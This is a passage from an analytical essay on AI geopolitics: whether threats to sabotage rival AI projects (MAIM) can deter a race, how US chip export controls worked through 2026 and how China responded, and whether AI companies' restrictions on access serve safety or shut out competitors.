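Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that states could do serious damage. They argue that powerful countries could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much effort that its owner would fall behind. They also set a modest standard for success: delaying the most destabilising projects for some years.

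By that standard, a delay could be enough. If the leading country is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by four, it loses its lead. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that the danger to a country comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so even stealing a model counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap. Sabotage might therefore keep one country from dominating the rest without stopping anyone from building superintelligence. That result could satisfy people who mainly fear American or Chinese domination, but not those who fear losing control of AI.

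### Would the threat change a government's mind?

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a country threatened with sabotage may as well take the chance and continue its AI programme, because it would lose the programme whether it gave in or was sabotaged.

The argument is easier to assess with numbers. Let V be the value a government places on winning the race, W the value of the AI it can keep if it complies, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Let K be any further loss it suffers if sabotage succeeds, such as damage to its power grid. Racing is then worth (1 − s) × V − s × K, and the government will hold back only if

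s > (V − W) ÷ (V + K).

The table sets V at 10.

| Value of the AI a government keeps by complying (W) | Further loss if sabotage succeeds (K) | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Certainty is not enough |
| 0 | 10 | More than 50% |
| 4 | 0 | More than 60% |
| 4 | 10 | More than 30% |

The RAND researchers' argument assumes that W and K are both zero, in which case even certain sabotage gives the government no reason to comply. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to make K large by extending to targets outside AI. The plan would then be to punish a country rather than disable a project, which is much more likely to escalate.

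Hendrycks and Khoja's reply amounts to raising W. They want governments to direct the threat at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a country could comply and still have useful AI. They add that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Its refusal to negotiate would also, in their view, reveal its intentions.

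These results depend on V, the value the government places on winning. If V were 100 instead of 10, then even with W at 4 and K at 10, sabotage would need an 87% chance of success to deter the government. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, because governments will risk sabotaging a nuclear power only if they believe that AI could bring total dominance, and a rival that believes the same will be very hard to deter.

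Fear of losing control could help prevent a race by making winning look less attractive. Caution could also help, because leaders may dislike a gamble even when its average payoff is good, as MIRI acknowledges.

### Would it lead to war?

The RAND researchers warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals are defending themselves. They also argue that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

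MAIM's proponents are right that governments already have reasons to consider sabotage. But they also want governments to prepare more cyberattacks and publicize their willingness to use them, and a rival could easily mistake those preparations for the start of an attack. Self-defence would also be a weak legal excuse for bombing a project whose threat was still years away.

Wildeford and Delaney think a threat of sabotage might not be believable. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as proof that vague threats work, but if it does deter severe cyberattacks, it could also deter a severe one on American data centres. China could still try milder sabotage, which would carry less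 risk of war but be less likely to stop American AI development.

The commitment problem suggests a better argument for MAIM. If rivals could always disable a rising country's AI, they could enforce its promise not to exploit its future strength, and they would have less reason to attack early. This works only as long as the rising country stays vulnerable. Better AI might help it find the flaws in its own networks and shut its rivals out, which would again give them a reason to attack while they still could.

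### What if countries disperse or hide their computing power?

MAIM relies on the present concentration of compute. Very large data centres are easy to monitor because they are so visible, but this also makes them easy to attack, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf showed. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that if much of a country's economy depends on a few dozen enormous campuses, defence planners will have to consider how to protect them from sabotage, hacking and conventional attack.

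Suppose instead that a developer spreads a million H100-equivalents evenly over 20 sites. An attacker finds 16 of them and disables 90% of the chips at each. The developer still has 280,000 H100-equivalents, so a training run that would have taken six months takes about 21. It might take longer, because chips in different cities exchange data more slowly than chips in one building. The attacker has risked a war to delay the run by about 15 months, or less if the developer can rent replacements.

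Spreading computing power over many protected sites would make a sudden attack less tempting, but it would also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on to restrain a race. This is why RAND researchers who worry about preventive war suggest dispersal, while Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave data centres exposed. Wildeford and Delaney describe a third strategy, in which the United States would protect its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but say it would preserve the chance of an outright American victory and is not obviously more dangerous than MAIM would be without clear rules.

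Hiding computing power is worse for stability than spreading it openly. A rival that knows about 20 protected sites can estimate what they can do, but can only guess about a secret one. Moving computing power underground would also take years and could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, so the most dangerous time might be during construction.

Today's data centres run consumer services alongside research, so a rival can't disable the research without disrupting the services. Developers could do their most advanced research at separate sites, which would be easier to inspect and would limit the harm to everyone else in an attack. But few companies would want to reveal which of their buildings are most valuable unless their competitors did the same.

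### What CNAS recommended in 2026

In the summer of 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, put the idea of stopping a rival's AI by force in headlines around the world. One of the nine recommendations in its executive summary is to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. Another is to create diplomatic channels for discussing AI with China and with American allies. The summary does not recommend attacking China.

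A scenario exercise is a rehearsal, usually around a table. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series that RAND already runs, called "Day After AGI". Participants face an imaginary national crisis and work out what it means for the country, led by someone playing the national security adviser. Officials could come away from such an exercise convinced that a strike would fail.

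Many of the headlines described something more drastic. In the title *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Collins (2026) attributed that instruction to Stokes. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, called the strikes a proposal, though the OECD notes that such entries are not its official view. The Chinese news portal 中华网 (2026) also used the word "propose" in its headline, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, along with the phrase "reckless in the extreme", but its summary of the article says only that CNAS publicly discussed such measures.

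Stokes himself has discussed sabotage and military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on how a country that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or hacking, and also quotes the remark that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes described military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

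These passages show that Stokes wants the government to study and prepare for strikes as one option among several, including diplomacy, espionage and cyberattack. It is fair to say that he urged the United States to consider strikes, but not that he urged it to bomb China. Even the suggestion to consider strikes alarmed some experts, including William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. He said that attacking data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

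The exercise would face the same uncertainty about red lines as MAIM. CNAS concedes that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Officials could therefore plan to stop a project that China is not pursuing with much determination.

MAIM depends on governments understanding each other's threats correctly. The coverage is a small example of how that can go wrong, because a suggestion for an exercise was reported to Chinese readers within days as a proposal for military strikes.

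### Enforcing a ban by force

Some of the coverage compared Stokes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had written in *TIME* in 2023 about bombing data centres. Yudkowsky's proposal was different because he called for an international agreement to stop the development of frontier AI everywhere, including in the countries that signed it. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the ban, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

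Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Yudkowsky proposes instead that many governments agree on a limit beforehand, obey it themselves and use force only against violators. A country could then be sure of avoiding attack by staying below the limit, and an attack on a violator would be less likely to look like an attempt to gain an advantage.

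A country that never signed the treaty might not see much difference. A treaty binds only its members, so bombing an outsider would normally need the approval of the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. If one of those three stayed outside the agreement, enforcing it there by airstrike would mean attacking a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Their view on the need for force is therefore close to Yudkowsky's. MIRI's essay tries to combine the two approaches by drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could see a violation long before it produced a dangerous AI, and would have more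 time to respond without bombing. But the limit would rule out much useful and harmless AI, which the leading countries would have to give up while the danger was still disputed.

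## Do chip export controls hold rivals back, and what do they provoke?

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to slow China's AI development by denying it the best chips. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring a product abroad without a government licence. They have probably left China with considerably less computing power than it would otherwise have. They have also led China to restrict exports of its own, and some analysts fear that they make a war over Taiwan more likely.

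### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip export rules and issues the licences. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination country and the buying company.

BIS rates chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip generally needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need one if they pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, because otherwise a buyer could get round the limit by joining many small chips.

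A sale also needs a licence if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Nvidia needs one to sell H100s to a Brazilian subsidiary of Alibaba, for example. The same rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

American export controls can also apply to chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover a chip made in Taiwan if the factory relies on certain American technology or equipment, as every leading-edge factory does.

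A licence requirement can still allow some sales, depending on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses almost every application. Under case-by-case review, it may approve a sale if the exporter meets its conditions. Much of the recent argument in Washington has been about which policy should apply to China.

### Four years of changing rules

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a high TPP and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling customers in China versions with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test and added the headquarters test. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was low enough for the chip to be sold without a licence.

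In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the licence requirement to nearly the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that it covered a vast range of mainstream products, whatever their use, and risked undermining American leadership. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

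That announcement gave exporters reason to wonder whether BIS had stopped enforcing the headquarters test as well as the new worldwide requirement, because the January rule had moved the test into the same part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test had applied all along, though data centres could go on using the chips they had. Nobody knew how many chips had been exported in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

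Meanwhile, the administration had become more willing to allow direct chip sales to China. It barred sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again a few months later, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the much faster H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they were already on sale in the United States and had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

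| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Direct sales to China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay chip deliveries to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. For any chip, the maker can ship to China at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China. The US Treasury also collects a 25% tariff on the chips, though critics question whether the tariff is legal.

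Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, calculates that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s. Chinese companies owned 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips, and the purchase would have increased that total by almost half. Khawam also reports that two CNAS researchers think BIS would struggle to verify the certifications, because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China.

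### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US government released a rule aimed at chips that Chinese companies use but don't own, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that renting chips abroad had been legal because BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre that exporters could not legally ship to Shanghai.

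BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with this by controlling the chips that go into such data centres. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the embargoed countries. A data centre that starts serving such companies after buying its chips needs a licence too. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face restrictions on future exports. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

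A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly 0.05% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. To keep renting a million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 sites that don't share work. They could run finished models that way, but they could hardly train a large new one.

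The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Amazon can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. American companies are easier for BIS to supervise, but the exemption also gives more of the region's computing power to the firms that already own most of the world's. These firms must still follow the separate rule on serving Chinese customers.

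Governments that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on their exports to the United States, or new licence requirements. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show a factory that their designs are not AI chips. It formally repealed the worldwide rule of January 2025, which nobody had enforced.

BIS (2026) issued the rule, but its press release described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had complained that Commerce alone opposed blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but the company denies breaking any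 rules. President Trump said one side in the dispute wanted friendship with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and he called both views acceptable, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The controls still leave a gap for chips in the United States. Selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export, so a Chinese company can still build a data centre there and use it from China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

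### What Congress may add

In December 2026, negotiators put three other bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, into the annual defence bill. As of 9 December, the text was on its way to the House Rules Committee and both chambers still had to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, with support from both parties, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

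The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced chips like exports of weapons. Khawam describes the version that a House committee approved in January by 42 votes to 2. Before licensing H200-class chips for China, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, and Congress could vote to stop the sale. The department would have to refuse licences for anything faster. It would also have to refuse them for any H200-class chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another product to fit just under the limit. The bill would also cancel existing licences.

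The notice period may matter less than the outright ban. Congress has had the same power over arms sales for 50 years, and its members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales. None has succeeded, because the president can veto them.

The Chip Security Act would make exporters track their chips using a feature that confirms each chip's location. That would help with smuggling but not with rented chips, which stay at their declared location. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, so it would affect Huawei's future output more than Nvidia's sales.

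### Security reasons and commercial interests

BIS says that advanced AI could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and could aid its espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. BIS earlier cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and the armed forces share technology. If the army can end up using a chip sold to a retailer, a licence that depends on the buyer's promises offers little protection.

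The November rule's stated purpose is to "undermine" the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, which goes further than denying chips to the Chinese army. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI, and called China "our foremost enemy" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A Chinese official could conclude from these public statements alone that the policy aims to keep China behind.

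As the White House's adviser on AI, David Sacks argued that selling chips to China serves American security. If China's AI runs on American chips, he said, the United States keeps some leverage over it, while a ban hands the market to Huawei. Nvidia and AMD have a financial interest in this argument, since Chinese firms want to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Khawam reports that about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in strikingly similar posts within two days. Some of the influencers had ties to a public relations firm, but nobody has shown who paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to them.

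Supporters of the controls have commercial interests too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would offer stronger models at lower prices if they had more chips. When factories can't meet demand, the controls also leave more chips for American AI companies to buy.

These interests give Beijing grounds to doubt that the controls are only about security, especially when the United States allows H200 sales in exchange for a 25% charge, but they don't show which side is right.

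### Have the controls held China back?

Nvidia told investors in 2023 that 20–25% of its data-centre revenue had been coming from China and other restricted countries. If China had kept buying at that rate, it might now own about a fifth of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025 it owned about 9%, including smuggled chips, and had the use of about 14% when chips rented abroad are included. The controls may therefore have cut China's share by a third to a half. This rough estimate is probably too high, because American companies have increased their data-centre spending much faster than Chinese ones, so China's share would have fallen anyway.

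Chinese developers say they are short of compute. At a conference in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, citing mainly this shortage. Domestic chips fill only a small part of the gap. Based on Khawam's figures, Chinese factories would make the equivalent of roughly 450,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of what Chinese companies were renting abroad by ChinaTalk's estimate.

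The best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so the controls seem to have limited how many copies China can run more than how good its models are. The success of one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, drew attention to China's use of rented chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency had begun mapping how Chinese companies gained access to these chips.

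Smuggling has weakened the controls, perhaps by more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests. Nanos and colleagues say that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power in the first part of Colossus 2. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, so a mix of older chips might come to a million. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also covers most of 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not.

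Customs records provide part of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears in Taiwan's records as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. Ordinary servers, which need no licence, account for some of the gap. But the units arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They put the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices are suggestive, but they don't show which chips the servers contained.

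The early effects of the November rule look substantial. Nvidia's sellers reportedly told smaller cloud companies that they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Banks reportedly paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants, and some owners tried to sell their chips. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). Some of this began before the rule. A week earlier, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and soaring black-market prices.

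By ChinaTalk's figures, losing all the chips it rents would cut China's total from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. The actual loss will depend on how many licences BIS grants, which two departments of the same government disagree about. Some of the rented chips may also end up in China later if their owners sell them to dealers.

### How China has responded

China's strongest response has been to restrict mineral exports. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, used in specialised chips and sensors. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chips and memory, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

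The sharpest exchange came in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September, BIS extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a firm already on the list, adding thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October, China copied the US foreign direct product rule and used it against the United States. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. China would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with military uses, case by case.

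Both governments backed down within weeks. The United States suspended its new ownership rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to a Federal Register notice (2025), and China suspended its October measures for a year. The episode suggests that each can now hurt the other enough to force a retreat. Since then, the United States has been less able to tighten controls without harm to itself. That may restrain it, but every new rule also risks another round of retaliation. The United States issued the November 2026 rule a week after the suspension was due to end, as Trump set off for a summit with Xi Jinping.

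China has also turned down chips the United States was willing to sell. In 2025 it told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and it had them pause orders when the H200 became available. Later it gave some of them conditional approval to buy the H200, reportedly on the understanding that they would buy domestic chips too. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

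Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thinks China's refusals are almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But refusing also makes sense on Copeland's account of trade, in which a country gains from imports only if it is confident they will continue. In under 20 months, the United States banned the H20, allowed it, offered a faster chip and then moved to restrict rented chips. A Chinese planner would have little reason to be confident of future supply, and could limit the damage from the next cut-off by not depending on American chips.

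This weakens both sides' arguments in Washington. Sacks was right that Chinese chipmakers benefit when Nvidia is shut out, since Beijing itself keeps Nvidia out to help them. But selling more chips will not produce the leverage he wanted if Beijing limits its purchases to avoid dependence. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor association, told state media that the purpose of importing is "to catch up better".

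It is harder to tell whether the controls have sped up China's own chip industry. Because of them, Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. But China had already been spending heavily to replace foreign chips since 2014, and its factories are limited more by a shortage of advanced machines and memory than by a lack of buyers. Controls on chips probably help Huawei, but controls on machines and memory hold it back, and that effect seems larger for now.

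### Do the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

Taiwan's chip factories may protect the island, because a war would probably destroy or disable them and everyone would suffer. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that American export controls weaken this protection. If China can't buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, it has less to lose when the factories stop. The United States would have much more to lose, because it depends on them for nearly all its AI chips.

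The argument is fairly weak as a claim about China's own losses. The controls cover AI chips and blacklisted companies, but TSMC still makes many other chips for Chinese customers, including an advanced phone processor for Xiaomi. Epoch AI's estimate that China is more exposed to semiconductor shocks than the United States is further evidence against it. China would also lose more than chips in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year, counting sanctions and lost trade.

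In the earlier example of a preventive war, where the cost of war was 0.3, the declining side attacked if it thought a harmful shift in power was more than 75% likely. If access to Taiwanese AI chips made up a tenth of that cost, losing that access beforehand would lower the threshold to 70%. If it made up half, the threshold would fall to 55%. A tenth seems closer to the truth than a half, unless leaders come to see AI as the main source of national power.

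Thompson's point about relative losses is harder to answer. Suppose the United States has 7 units of compute and China has 1, and that in peacetime both grow 2.5-fold a year. After two years they would have about 44 and 6. If a war instead stops production in Taiwan and nobody can replace it, the United States stays at 7 and China's own factories bring it to perhaps 1.5. China then has a quarter of the compute it would have had in peace, but the American lead has shrunk from 7:1 to less than 5:1. A Chinese government that cared only about that ratio would count this as a gain.

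That calculation leaves out factories elsewhere, including TSMC's own in Arizona, which would reduce the harm to the United States. It also assumes that Chinese factories could keep running without foreign parts and chemicals during a war. Few governments would accept a ruined economy to narrow a rival's lead in computing power, though they might if they believed the lead was about to become permanent dominance, a belief that also makes every other kind of preventive attack more likely.

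Defenders of the controls reply that selling China more chips is also dangerous, because better AI could help its armed forces win a war over Taiwan. They can add that Beijing's claim to the island is far older than the AI industry. Xi and his predecessors have treated unification as a matter of sovereignty, and no public evidence shows that chip controls have changed Beijing's timetable. Beijing is also choosing to reduce its dependence on Taiwanese chips, so lifting the controls might not restore much of the protection that Thompson values.

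A middle course would be to sell China somewhat older chips in peacetime and threaten to stop if it attacks. The United States could not make that threat if it had already cut off sales. This is the best argument for the H200 policy, but it works only if China is willing to become dependent on these chips and BIS can keep them from the armed forces that the policy is meant to deter.

### How far the comparison with 1941 goes

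Chip export controls resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan partly because of geography. The United States withheld oil that Japan could not produce, and the nearest large source was in weakly defended territory that Japan might seize. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from Taiwan, which China already claims. The commitment problem is also similar. Even if Washington lifted every control, China would still depend on a supplier that could reverse its policy, as it has done repeatedly since April 2025.

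In one respect, China has less of a way out than Japan had. The United States told Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina, but it has not named any action by China that would persuade it to sell China the best American chips. Its stated aim is to preserve an American lead, which China can satisfy only by staying behind.

The comparison fails because China probably could not run Taiwan's chip factories if it captured them, whereas Japan was soon pumping oil from the oilfields it captured. The factories would need spare parts from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and thousands of engineers willing to work for the occupier. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could shut down its machines in Taiwan remotely. China could still deny the factories to the United States.

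China also has choices that Japan lacked. It makes some AI chips, buys others on the black market and can respond to an embargo by withholding rare earths, whereas Japan supplied nothing essential to the United States. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons now. And a chip shortage doesn't impose a deadline on China as limited oil stocks did on Japan, especially since China's armed forces need only a small share of the chips it has.

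Most important, Japan's leaders expected to grow weaker at sea, whereas China's navy is still growing. China's leaders can reasonably expect a better military position around Taiwan in ten years than today, so they have a reason to wait. They would lose that reason if they became convinced that American AI was about to overturn the military balance. The chip controls would then look to them like a way to keep China from catching up in time.

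## When leading AI companies restrict access, whom does it protect?

AI companies also decide who may use their chips and models, and they often give safety as the reason. A restriction can serve safety and also protect the company from its competitors, so it helps to know how a company could profit from a restriction before judging particular cases.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule or contract that costs it money, provided its competitors lose more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors close. Predatory pricing costs the large firm money now for a gain that may never come. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all survive, because they produce less and the large firm can sell more or charge more. A mandatory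 product standard, for instance, may shut out competitors and cost the large firm almost nothing.

In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small ones follow it. The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than the large firm's own average cost. At the large firm's original output, the price rises by

m ÷ (1 + d ÷ (f × (1 − s))),

where m is the increase in what it costs the small firms to make one more unit, and s is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by d% and the small firms increase their output by f%. If s is 60%, d is 1 and f is 2, a rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $4. The large firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $4 to its own cost.

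Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with costs that grow with output. A licence is more like a fixed cost. Suppose a licence to sell advanced AI models costs every developer $50 million a year in testing, security and paperwork, and the market has one large developer and ten small ones.

| | Large developer | Each small developer |
|---|---|---|
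| Annual sales | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Profit without the licence | $2 billion | $30 million |
| Profit after paying for the licence | $1.95 billion | A loss of $20 million |

The small developers close. If the large one wins half of their combined $1 billion in sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $200 million from a licence that cost it $50 million. At that margin, it recovers more than the cost of the licence if it wins more than an eighth of their sales.

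The licence might still be a good idea. If each small developer had a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion disaster, its expected harm would be $100 million a year, far more than its profit. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from some rules. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But an exemption based on revenue would miss any small company that could build a dangerous model.

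The legal scholar Wesley Liebeler criticised a later version of the theory, which Salop developed with Thomas Krattenmaker. American courts had come to require proof that a practice harmed competition, and Liebeler objected to weakening that test for companies whose competitors had merely put them at a disadvantage, as an AI company also does to its competitors when it builds a better model.

Outsiders can rarely observe a company's motives, but some features of a restriction offer clues to them. The claim that a restriction is for safety is more believable if the restriction also binds the company that proposed it, addresses a specific, stated danger, lets outsiders check the facts, and ends when the danger does.

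### Deals between cloud companies and AI developers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded internal documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to its report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively.

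The developers agreed to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. In its 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, Anthropic committed to spending $4 billion over five years. If providing $4 billion of cloud services costs Amazon $2.5 billion, Amazon has in effect paid $2.5 billion for $4 billion of shares. Few investors without data centres could match that offer.

These deals can make computing power more expensive or harder to get for everyone else. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Some developers waited months to rent chips. The deals can also hurt competing cloud companies by taking away their largest potential customers. The FTC's staff raised the possibility that a cloud company would withhold chips from its partner's competitors, but did not report that any had done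 so. In their report, the staff took no position on whether anyone broke the law.

*Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a purer case of exclusion, in which the aluminium company Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities in 1914 not to supply its competitors, without buying any power from those utilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have used the computing power they bought. In a shortage, any very large purchase raises costs for other buyers, whatever the motive. Contracts that forbade a cloud company to serve competitors would be better evidence of a plan to exclude them, as would chips left idle.

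One possible safety argument for the partnerships is that a few large cloud companies may guard model weights better than many small ones could. But none of the main terms the FTC describes depends on a danger or ends when the danger passes. Outsiders also can't easily check the contracts, and the published report has many details blacked out. The deals look like ordinary commerce, with side effects that a competition regulator should watch.

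The developers also take a risk when they partner with cloud companies. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another document mentioned the danger of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

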